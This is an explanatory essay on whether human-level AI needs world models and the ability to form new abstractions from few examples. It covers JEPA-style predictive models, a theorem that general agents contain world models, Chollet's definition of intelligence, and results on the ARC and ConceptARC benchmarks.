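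Craik thought that a model has to work like the thing it models in the respects that matter, but doesn't have to look like it. One of his examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of wheels and pulleys that looks nothing like the sea. It adds up several regular oscillations, much as the pulls of the sun and moon combine to produce the tide, and so gives the height of the tide at future dates. Unlike a street map, it shows how the thing it models changes over time.

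An animal without such a model could still learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards, but what it learned would be tied to one goal. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, describes the same limitation in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. A new task means a new reward, so the system has to relearn its behaviour from scratch. Knowledge of how the world responds to actions, however, carries over to the new task.

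### Why people learn from so little

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, 2017) argued that models of this kind explain how people learn so much from so few examples. One of its examples was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. After about 924 hours of practice, a well-known game-playing network scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player who had practiced for about two hours. Later versions came much closer but still needed hundreds of hours. People can also switch goals immediately, for example if asked to finish with the lowest possible score or to beat a friend by as little as possible. A network that has only learned which moves raise the score has to be retrained.

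Lake and colleagues attributed the difference partly to three kinds of knowledge. The first is intuitive physics. Infants a few months old expect objects to persist when out of sight and to move along continuous paths. Adults may judge whether a tower of blocks will fall by running a rough mental simulation, which they could also use to predict which way it will fall and what would happen if someone bumped the table. A network that learned to judge towers of two to four blocks needed at least 100,000 examples, and it learned only whether they would fall.

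Intuitive psychology explains people's actions by their goals and beliefs. Someone who sees an expert Frostbite player avoid the birds can infer that the birds are dangerous without losing a life to one.

Causal models represent how a situation came about as well as which things tend to appear together. Lake and colleagues give the example of a captioning program that described a photograph of people caught in a storm as a group of people standing on a beach. The program recognised some of what was in the picture but missed what was happening.

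This is mainly an argument about efficiency. It shows that world models are useful, but not that they are necessary, because a machine that can practise for thousands of hours may not need to learn as fast as a person. In some work, though, there are no earlier examples to practise on, as when an engineer investigates the first failure of a new kind of bridge.

### Predicting representations

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and long led AI research at Meta, has made the most detailed proposal for how a machine could learn a world model by watching. He published it in 2022 as the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

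A network can learn from video by predicting the next frame pixel by pixel, but much of what a camera records is unpredictable. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the exact position of every leaf on a tree. A network that predicts pixels uses much of its capacity on details like these. If a ball could roll either left or right, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is a blur of both outcomes. Text is easier in this respect, because a language model can give each possible next word a probability.

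A JEPA predicts a representation of the next frame and not the frame itself. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use a version with two parts. An encoder turns the current frame into a list of numbers, z_t. A predictor takes this list and the action a_t, such as a movement of a robot arm, and outputs a guess ẑ_{t+1} at the list for the next frame. Training reduces the squared distance between the guess and the list that the encoder actually produces:

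L_pred = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖²

If the guess is (0.4, 1.2) and the encoder produces (0.5, 1.0), the loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. Because the encoder learns too, it can reduce the loss by keeping predictable details, such as the path of a car, and leaving out unpredictable ones, such as the movement of leaves.

### Collapse and its remedies

The encoder can also reduce the loss by leaving out all information about the frames. If it turns every frame into (1, 1), the predictor only has to output (1, 1), and the loss is zero. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPAs since 2022 has gone into preventing it.

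V-JEPA 2, which Meta trained to fill in hidden parts of videos, takes its targets from a second encoder whose weights are a running average of the first one's. Training never directly adjusts the targets to make them easier to predict. The method works in practice, but Maes and colleagues point out that theorists have a limited understanding of why, since it does not in general minimise any well-defined quantity. Another way to prevent collapse is to freeze an encoder that is already trained, but the world model is then limited to what that encoder learned.

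LeWorldModel adds a single term to the loss:

L = L_pred + λ · SIGReg(Z)

Here Z is a batch of representations and λ, which Maes and colleagues set to 0.1, controls the strength of the second term. SIGReg picks 1,024 random directions, projects the representations onto each, and measures how far the resulting numbers are from a bell curve. A collapsed encoder maps every frame to the same point, so the projections form a spike in every direction and the penalty is large. Checking one direction at a time is enough in principle, because a theorem guarantees that a cloud of points with the right shape along every direction has the right shape overall.

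The target shape is a round cloud with the same bell-shaped spread in all directions. *LeJEPA* (2025), which introduced SIGReg, proves that this shape minimises the worst-case error on later tasks and reports tests on more than 60 network designs. A rule for how any learner should arrange its representations would be an important regularity, but this one is in dispute. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that networks trained with LeJEPA do not reach the target shape. In such a cloud, a point's distance from the centre is independent of its direction, but the other part of LeJEPA's loss ties the two together. Their method, which drops the independence requirement, matched LeJEPA's accuracy on a standard image benchmark in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data, and its final accuracy was 1.8 points higher.

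### Planning by search

Once trained, the model can plan much as Craik described. To move a block to a target position, LeWorldModel

1. encodes a picture of the current scene and a picture of the goal;
2. generates many random sequences of actions;
3. uses the predictor repeatedly to work out the representation that each sequence would lead to;
4. scores each sequence by the squared distance between that final representation and the goal's;
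5. generates new sequences that resemble the best ones, and repeats until it has a good plan.

Small errors build up when the predictor works from its own predictions, so long plans are unreliable. The system therefore carries out only the first few actions, looks at the scene again and makes a new plan.

### Results and AMI Labs

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of internet video, then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The resulting system could plan how to pick up and place objects with robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. It had no training on those tasks and received no rewards, but people gave it pictures of the goals. This lends some support to LeCun's idea that a machine can learn most of what it needs by observing and a little by acting.

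LeWorldModel is tiny by comparison, with 15 million weights, and trains on a single graphics chip in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than systems that rely on large pretrained encoders. On a task of pushing a block into place, its success rate was 18% higher than the closest earlier method's. Maes and colleagues also used probes to read physical quantities from its representations. In a test that resembles the looking-time experiments with infants, its prediction errors reliably flagged physically implausible events.

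A model that predicts well can still lack part of what Lake and colleagues meant by causal understanding. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) examines questions about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. For example, a world model might predict that a boat will travel 10 metres at full throttle and 5 at half throttle. At full throttle the boat actually travels 7, because of a current missing from the model's inputs, and the question is how far it would have gone at half throttle in the same current. The paper proves that models trained only on what did happen cannot answer such questions on their own, however much data they have. It proposes adding the difference between the two predictions to the observed result, which gives 7 + (5 − 10) = 2 metres. On four simulators, this raised the share of variation that the answers explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. The method assumes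 that the current changes the distance by the same amount at any throttle. If a damaged propeller had instead reduced all thrust to 70%, the right answer would have been 3.5 metres.

All these results concern physical control over short periods, which is a small part of human work. LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to develop the approach at a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs). The Paris company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that it was starting with fundamental research and would not have a product in three months. Later in the year a co-founder, Michael Rabbat, said that AMI was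 still researching and building, and gave no product plans or timetable, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*. The forecasting company FutureSearch says LeCun has indicated that there may be no product for about five years. It expects language models to have transformed society by then.

### A theorem about general agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, every capable machine has a world model, which evidence from people and robots can't establish.

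Richens and colleagues consider an environment with a finite number of states, in which an agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always knows which state it is in and has at least two actions available. When it takes action a in state s, it ends up in state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′|s,a). They define a world model as an estimate of these probabilities that is close to the true ones.

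The agent receives goals, such as "reach the workshop, then press the switch and have the light come on". A goal can also offer a choice between sequences like this. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent's policy is the rule that determines, without randomness, its next action from the goal and what has happened so far. The key assumption is that, for every goal of depth up to n, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If δ is 0.1, it succeeds at least 90% as often. The theorem holds regardless of how the agent learned or what is inside it.

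It says that the policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an event with a probability of 0.5, an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101 gives an estimate within about 0.075 of the true value. At n = 10,001, the estimate is within 0.0075. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must encode an accurate model if it maintains that rate on deep enough goals. But for an event with a probability of 0.001, the error in the first agent's estimate could be almost five times the probability, so the agent need not encode how likely such a rare event is.

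The proof gives a recipe for extracting the model by offering the agent choices. Imagine a door that opens on 70% of pushes and always swings shut again. A researcher asks a robot to achieve either of two things:

- step left, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times;
- step right, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

When k is 6, the second option has a 65% chance of success, so a good agent steps right. When k is 7, the first option has a 62% chance, so the agent steps left. The switch at seven out of ten indicates a probability of about 0.7. If the door opened on 40% of pushes, the agent would switch at k = 4. An agent with δ = 0.1 has to choose correctly in these cases, because stepping left at k = 6 or right at k = 7 would succeed far too rarely. With δ = 0.5, it could step left at k = 6, which would make the estimate less accurate.

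Few real agents are competent at every goal, so Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents could handle deeper goals.

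### Which agents escape it

The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even though its policy gives no information about the probabilities. It only has to know which action is best, and many different sets of probabilities make the same action best. The theorem also implies little about agents that pursue only a few goals or that nearly always fail.

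Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that agents can only partly observe. For random choices, the proof requires δ to be below 0.5. Cifuentes also shows that the agent can be less general than the original result required. It only needs to handle goals that offer a choice between two sequences, and the error then shrinks faster as the goals get deeper.

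A human-level AI would have to pursue long and varied goals, so it is the kind of agent the theorem is about, though the real world is far messier than the theorem's environments. The argument implies that it would need a model only of the parts of the world where it can reliably achieve such goals.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that someone who knows the policy can calculate the transition probabilities, but, as Richens and colleagues make clear, it doesn't show that any state inside the agent encodes them or that the agent uses them to plan. A gigantic lookup table, which nobody could build in practice, would satisfy the theorem as well as a planner that runs simulations, so we can infer little from it about the model's form. The model could be a set of symbols, a JEPA's list of numbers, or something distributed across a network.

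The theorem also doesn't require an agent to have much causal knowledge. An agent that knows only that a thermometer's reading and the room's temperature rise and fall together can predict both without knowing which causes the other. Its predictions fail when someone holds a match under the thermometer. Earlier work by Richens and Tom Everitt showed that agents that can adapt to a wide enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model. So adapting to new environments takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

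The result is still stronger than an older one that sounds similar. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that Conant and Ashby showed only that the best regulator responds to each state in a fixed way. A device that did the same thing in every state would count as a model by that standard.

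Richens and colleagues conclude that researchers have good reason to build systems that learn a world model explicitly, since learning one is unavoidable. Explicit learning may be more efficient, but the theorem does not support LeCun's design over others. If a language model trained only to predict text became general enough, it would have to contain a world model too.

### One term for several things

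The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell has pointed out that "world model" has no agreed definition. Recent surveys say much the same, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". For Richens and colleagues, a world model predicts what follows from each action. Others use the term for a representation of the current state alone, such as the positions of pieces on a board. In World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), the term means a system that generates images, video and three-dimensional scenes. PAN 2, a model from a university in Abu Dhabi, combines two of these ideas. It predicts changes in an internal representation and then turns them back into video, so that people can compare the predictions with what really happens, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026). LeBrun predicted in March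 2026 that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise funding.

The claim that human-level AI needs a world model becomes trivial under the broadest definitions of the term. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, points out that any language model fits the formal definition if one counts the text so far as the state and the next word as the action. The "world" then changes only when a word is added to the text. That definition would settle the dispute over whether AI needs a world model without showing whether the system can predict what happens when a glass is dropped.

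The ambiguity of "world model" is a good reason to be careful with evidence. A convincing video of a falling glass doesn't show that the system that made it represents the glass as an object, and a representation of a chessboard doesn't show that a network can plan. But the case for world models still holds as long as each argument keeps to one meaning. Craik, LeCun, and Richens and colleagues all mean a model that can predict the results of actions.

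### Does a world model amount to understanding?

In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue that a system could have a good world model and still lack human-level understanding. One of their examples comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To test whether 641 is prime, someone sets up 641 dominoes in the input section and knocks over the first. If the machine finds a divisor, a certain line of dominoes falls, but in this case the line stays up. A system that tracks every domino could explain that the first domino in that line stayed up because nothing hit it, but the better explanation is that 641 is prime.

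One reply is to include "641 is prime" among the world model's states. Gupta and Pruthi anticipate this reply and object that a framework flexible enough to include any such state explains little and is hard to refute. That is a fair objection to treating world models as a full theory of understanding, but the abstract state is still useful in practice. Someone who knows what the machine computes can immediately predict that the same line will stay up for 643 and fall for 645, whereas a system that only tracks dominoes has to simulate each case from the beginning. The example suggests that a world model needs abstraction to be useful, but it is no evidence that a machine could do without the model.

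Their other examples are harder to answer this way. Mathematicians can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order. Don Zagier published a one-sentence proof about which primes are sums of two squares, which many mathematicians find easy to verify but hard to understand. A student could picture electrons jumping between orbits in Niels Bohr's model of the atom without knowing that Bohr introduced the jumps to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies. Knowing which problem an idea solves is part of a scientist's work, and predicting the next state of an atom or a proof doesn't provide that knowledge. Gupta and Pruthi claim only that a world model isn't enough for this kind of understanding, not that AI can't have it.

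### Whether text is enough

LeCun's most controversial claim is that language models will never reach human level because they learn from text. AMI Labs likewise holds that "real intelligence does not start in language". LeCun accepts that language models are becoming very good at writing code, but in a lecture quoted by Fortune (2026) he called them "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world".

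One of LeCun's arguments compares amounts of data, and Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* gives the figures. A large language model might train on 20 trillion word pieces of about 3 bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and at 2 megabytes a second the eyes have sent the brain roughly 100 terabytes. So a small child has seen at least as much data as the model was trained on, though a person would need many lifetimes to read the model's training text.

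The comparison shows that vision is a rich source of data, but the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from it. One moment of vision is nearly the same as the next, while text records what people thought worth writing down. People born blind also learn how objects fall and roll, from far less data. They can still touch and act on things, so their case is stronger evidence against the importance of data volume than against the importance of contact with the world.

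Dubois replies to LeCun that words are only a language model's interface and that its representations are in its internal activity. Some experiments have found representations of board positions or geographical locations inside trained networks. If predicting text well requires knowing about the things the text describes, training could produce a world model without contact with those things. Dubois agrees with LeCun that current language models cannot plan through action in the physical world, but sees a gradual path towards such planning. A network can learn to predict several words at once, then a summary of the text to come, then its own next internal state, all from ordinary text. Only the last step, to a JEPA that predicts the effects of actions, needs recordings of actions and their results. Dubois estimates that there are about a billion such samples, compared with some ten trillion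 word pieces of text.

Eric Xing, whose institute built PAN 2, compares learning from text to learning to swim from theory. Swimming is hard to learn that way because it depends on fast adjustments that nobody writes down. The analogy is weaker for the intellectual work that human-level AI has to do. A lot of that work is about the physical world, such as planning a building site or diagnosing a faulty engine, but much of what engineers and mechanics know is in writing. Text would be insufficient only where the work depends on details that people notice but never record.

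A future system might also learn from both text and video. Assran and colleagues connected a language model to V-JEPA 2's encoder, which was trained on video without any language. The combined system achieved the best results among models of its size on several video question-answering tests, including 84% on a test of perception and reasoning. A world model learned from video can therefore give a language model knowledge it could not get from text.

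## The case for forming new abstractions from few examples

An accountant who reads a new tax rule with two worked examples can apply it to hundreds of clients. No earlier case covers the rule, so the accountant has to work out what the two examples share and which details don't matter. Many researchers think a human-level AI would need this ability to form new abstractions quickly, however much it already knew. A family of puzzles called ARC has become the best-known test of this ability.

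### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet (2019), who created the puzzles, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill at a known task by building in more knowledge or training on more examples. A chess program built this way may beat every grandmaster but be unable to learn draughts. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice on tasks that neither knew in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

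Chollet's formula measures everything in lengths of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task well enough is 1,000 bits long. Three quantities are then fractions of that length:

- P, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system's initial knowledge already supplies.
- E, for experience, is the relevant new information that the system receives in practice. Information that it fails to learn and has to see again counts again.
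- GD, for generalization difficulty, is the share still missing for someone who has both the system's initial knowledge and the shortest program that handles every practice example perfectly.

The intelligence of a system over a range of tasks is

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p_C · GD / (P + E) ].

Here θ is the skill level that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value of reaching it. The sum runs over every course of practice C that leads the system to a solution, with each weighted by its probability p_C.

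For example, a system might start with 600 of the 1,000 bits and receive 200 more during practice. If GD is 0.4, the fraction is 0.4 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5. A slower learner might start with the same knowledge but learn nothing from the examples until it sees them a third time. Its E is then 0.6, and its fraction is only 0.33. If a developer builds in the whole solution, GD is zero, so the fraction is zero however skilled the system is.

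Nobody can calculate I for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Chollet offers the formula as a guide to designing tests, not as the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

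The definition also sets a different standard from the ability to do human work. A machine can often make up for slow learning with more practice, as it can with the game Frostbite. It can't with the new tax rule, and most skilled jobs include some problems like that one.

### Carrying a concept to a new case

Chollet's definition specifies how fast a system should learn but not what it has to represent. Melanie Mitchell's account of concepts fills part of that gap. In Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding*, she describes concepts as mental models of categories, situations and events, which people can apply to new situations by analogy.

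Mitchell and Martha Lewis tested this with strings of letters. If "abcd" changes to "abce", then "ijkl" should change to "ijkm", because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. If b and u swap places in the alphabet, "qrst" should change to "qrsb", because b now comes after t. People still did well with altered alphabets, but the GPT models of 2024 did worse. Those models are long out of date, but the method is still useful. It keeps the concept of "the next one" and changes the alphabet, so a system that has only memorized the usual order will fail.

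### A puzzle with two rules

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles avoid language and learned symbols. They assume only basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry, which Chollet calls core knowledge and takes to be largely innate. Language models usually receive each grid as rows of numbers, with each number standing for a colour.

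The puzzle below is a simplified version of one that Beger, Yi, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. Each grid is a single row, and the output is a single cell.

| | Input | Right output | "Take the middle cell" | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 3 5 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Example 2 | 2 2 6 2 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
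| Example 3 | 9 4 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Test A | 1 6 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Test B | 7 2 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

A person who solved the original puzzle wrote that the answer is the colour in the middle. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 instead gave the rule that the answer is the second smallest of the numbers that appear least often, or the only one if there is just one. This shortcut fits all three examples and gets Test A right, but it fails on Test B. It also depends on the arbitrary numbers that stand for the colours. Swapping the labels 5 and 9 turns Example 1 into "3 9 8" with the answer 9, but the shortcut gives 8.

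The three examples fit both rules, so what a learner concludes depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to extend limited data in one way rather than another. Someone looking at coloured squares can easily see which is in the middle but can't see which has the larger number, whereas a system that reads numbers can use both facts equally easily.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

People take about 30 seconds on average to solve one of the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). They solved 64% of one public set in a study that Beger and colleagues cite. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of handwritten operations. The best score in the 2024 contest was 53.5%, from a method that briefly retrains a network on each puzzle's examples. Soon afterwards, a pre-release version of OpenAI's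 o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 76% at a low setting and 88% at a high one. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grid but requires several steps of reasoning, such as applying rules in sequence or treating shapes as symbols. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 people to confirm that every one was solvable, and the average puzzle took them about five minutes. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

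Chollet had expected networks to do much worse. In the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he compares a language model to a database that can blend the patterns it has stored but can't handle anything really new, and he attributes this limit to curve fitting itself. Plain language models, which answer without reasoning first, still performed poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. But reasoning models also learn by fitting curves to data, so their scores count against his explanation.

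High scores on these two tests may partly reflect practice. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched the numbers to the correct ARC colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The model had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training. A lab could also use a model to generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on them. In Chollet's terms, the same score would then indicate less intelligence, because the system would bring far more prior knowledge to each puzzle.

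To see how much familiar digits mattered, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&". In two runs on ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.2's scores fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On ARC-AGI-2 they fell from about 23% to about 15%. The familiar digits helped, but on ARC-AGI-1 the model kept more than four fifths of its score without them.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two set-ups

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players get a few buttons but aren't told the rules or the goal. They have to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning and plan their moves, so the test calls for a world model as well as new abstractions. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

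A system's score on each level is (h/a)², up to a cap, where h is the number of moves a typical successful human player takes to finish the level and a is the number the system takes. A system that takes twice as many moves as the human scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%.

The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person may not finish them all. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept the games that at least two of them completed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for the official scores.

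At launch, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 7.8% in July, and OpenAI found that the low score was partly due to the testing software. The software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. In long games, the software also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

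ARC Prize now reports results for two set-ups. In the standard one, every model uses the same minimal software and carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one uses the memory features the developer designed for that model. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

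ARC Prize defends the standard set-up because it allows fair comparisons between models, and thinks a future human-level system should be able to cope with it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the higher score to the surrounding software (the "harness"). But the adapted set-up improves the model's memory without giving it hints about the games. Human testers also remembered their reasoning between moves, so the adapted score better indicates whether the model can form the abstractions a game requires.

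In early tests, researchers wrote software that contained strategies for a few public games. One such program raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. The researchers had supplied much of what the model needed for the first game, and their strategy did not carry over to the second.

With the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In its notes on the standard set-up, it invented a shorthand for each game, such as a line recording the turn, the player's position, that the player was carrying nothing, and which way the player faced. This is strong evidence that the model can learn how an unfamiliar game works from little experience, but not that it learned the way people do. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) points out that a model can be as efficient as people without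 forming the same abstractions.

The games are also a narrow sample of what people learn. They have fixed rules and definite goals, which is one reason ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra has reached human-level intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly objects that Chollet's approach in general may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Labs could also train models on games that resemble the tests, as ARC Prize warns, and the scores alone can't rule this out.

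### Right answers from the wrong rule

Psychologists distinguish performance, such as a test score, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) examines competence more closely, using simple ARC-style puzzles grouped around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Several puzzles use each concept in different ways, so a solver that has grasped the concept should do well on all of them. Machines were far behind people at the time, and *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported that GPT-4 was also far behind.

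By 2025 the best models had caught up on accuracy. Beger and colleagues gave 480 ConceptARC tasks to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked for both the output grid and the rule in words. They then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended abstraction, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that did not fit. In a check on 192 rules, pairs of annotators agreed 85% of the time on average. The grids matched the stated rules in over 90% of the cases the team examined, so the rules were a reasonable guide to how the models had reached their answers.

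o3 got 75.6% of the grids right when it was given the puzzles as text and could use Python, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's and Gemini's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% of Claude's and about 7% of people's. The models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and values, while people's rules more often mentioned objects and shapes.

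The comparison with people is not quite fair, because people saw the grids as coloured pictures, and nobody has tested whether they would use the same shortcuts if they had to read the grids as numbers. The researchers also could not classify about 19% of the human rules for correct answers. Still, the study shows that a correct grid is weak evidence that the solver used the intended abstraction.

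An unintended rule can still be a good one. Beger and colleagues accept that unfamiliar patterns can be valuable, for instance in protein research. The shortcut in the puzzle above is a poor rule because it fails when the colours come in a different order, not because people wouldn't think of it.

### Wrong answers from the right rule

Accuracy can also underestimate a model's ability to find the intended rule. When Beger and colleagues presented the same puzzles as pictures, o3's accuracy fell to 29.2%, but its stated rule was the intended one for 40.0% of the tasks. Gemini's stated rule was the intended one for 23.5% of the tasks, but only 5.8% of its grids were correct.

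Much of the trouble was perception. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, and o3 got only 5.6% right when it couldn't use Python to analyse the image. A smaller number of answers failed because of formatting errors, such as rows of different lengths. The scoring requires every cell to be right, so an answer with one misplaced cell counts the same as one from a model that failed to infer the rule.

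### What newer models can do with a rule

Examiners assume that someone who passes a law exam can also do related things that the exam leaves out. Narayanan and Mitchell, in *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, point out that this doesn't follow for AI systems. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested the assumption in *PotARCin*, using 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Besides solving each puzzle in the usual way, the models had to

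1. write a program that carries out the rule;
2. judge whether new pairs of grids follow it;
3. make up a new pair that does;
4. repair a faulty pair;
5. work backwards from an output to a possible input.

The models solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles in the usual format, but passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58%. Part of the drop comes from requiring five passes, since a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59% of the time. To separate this effect from real inconsistency, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything. At least one failure occurred in 25.5% of trials with five different tests, compared with 20.2% of trials with five versions of the same test. Most failures on these puzzles therefore came from ordinary unreliability, and varying the tests added only a little.

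The models' answers were also inconsistent with their programs. When a model wrote a correct program for a rule but failed another test on the same puzzle, its wrong answer disagreed with the program 79% of the time. Each test began in a new session, so the model had to infer the rule again. The contradictions therefore show that the models did not reliably find or apply the same rule, not that they failed to retain one.

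On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time. Beger and colleagues did not formally study how people do on these tests, so nobody knows how far below human performance that is. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 also predate the sharp rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3, where neither got above 0.5%.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested reliability in another way in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generating 1,600 new puzzles with three examples and ten test grids each. They gave these to models with public weights, which are weaker than the best commercial ones. The top scorer, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It did well on puzzles about position, such as finding the centre, and worst on counting, ordering and comparing.

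The model's overall accuracy was 63%. If it had had a 63% chance on every grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles. It therefore seems to have had a reliable rule for some puzzles and a partial rule or shortcut for many others. Its internal activity grouped the puzzles by the operation they required, such as recolouring or moving objects, but Mondorf and colleagues did not test whether the model used this grouping.

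They also trained a network with only 18 million weights from scratch on the examples. With three examples per puzzle, it got 17.6% of the test grids right. With 24, it got 77.4% right and solved all ten grids in 58% of the puzzles. None of the language models had solved that many puzzles from three examples. Even a tiny network can learn many of these rules given enough examples. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in learning them from only a few.

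## The case that learning supplies the structure, or that none is required

The tiny network that solved so many ConceptARC-style puzzles learned their rules from examples. Many researchers expect training to produce the other capacities that human-level AI may need. They accept that the structure matters but don't think anyone has to design it. A more radical view is that an AI needs no particular kind of internal representation, as long as it can do the tasks required of it.

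### Symbols as a description of the problem

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between explaining what problem a mind solves and explaining how it solves it. He compared this to bird flight, where aerodynamics explains how wings can generate lift and the study of feathers, muscles and bones explains how a particular bird flies.

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, apply this distinction to symbols. On their view, the rules of grammar, logic and arithmetic correctly describe the problems that people solve. But a network can learn to approximate those rules without built-in symbols, and people's brains may do the same. Their argument runs as follows:

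1. The traditional evidence that minds use symbols comes from behaviour. People combine familiar ideas, produce sentences that nobody has said before, and learn from few examples.
2. Modern networks do these things too, and compare well with people if one judges both by the same standards.
3. The behaviour is therefore no longer good evidence that the mind works by manipulating symbols.
4. Networks behave this way only after training on data from symbolic systems, such as language, computer code and mathematics. Symbols therefore still help to explain what the networks have learned to approximate.

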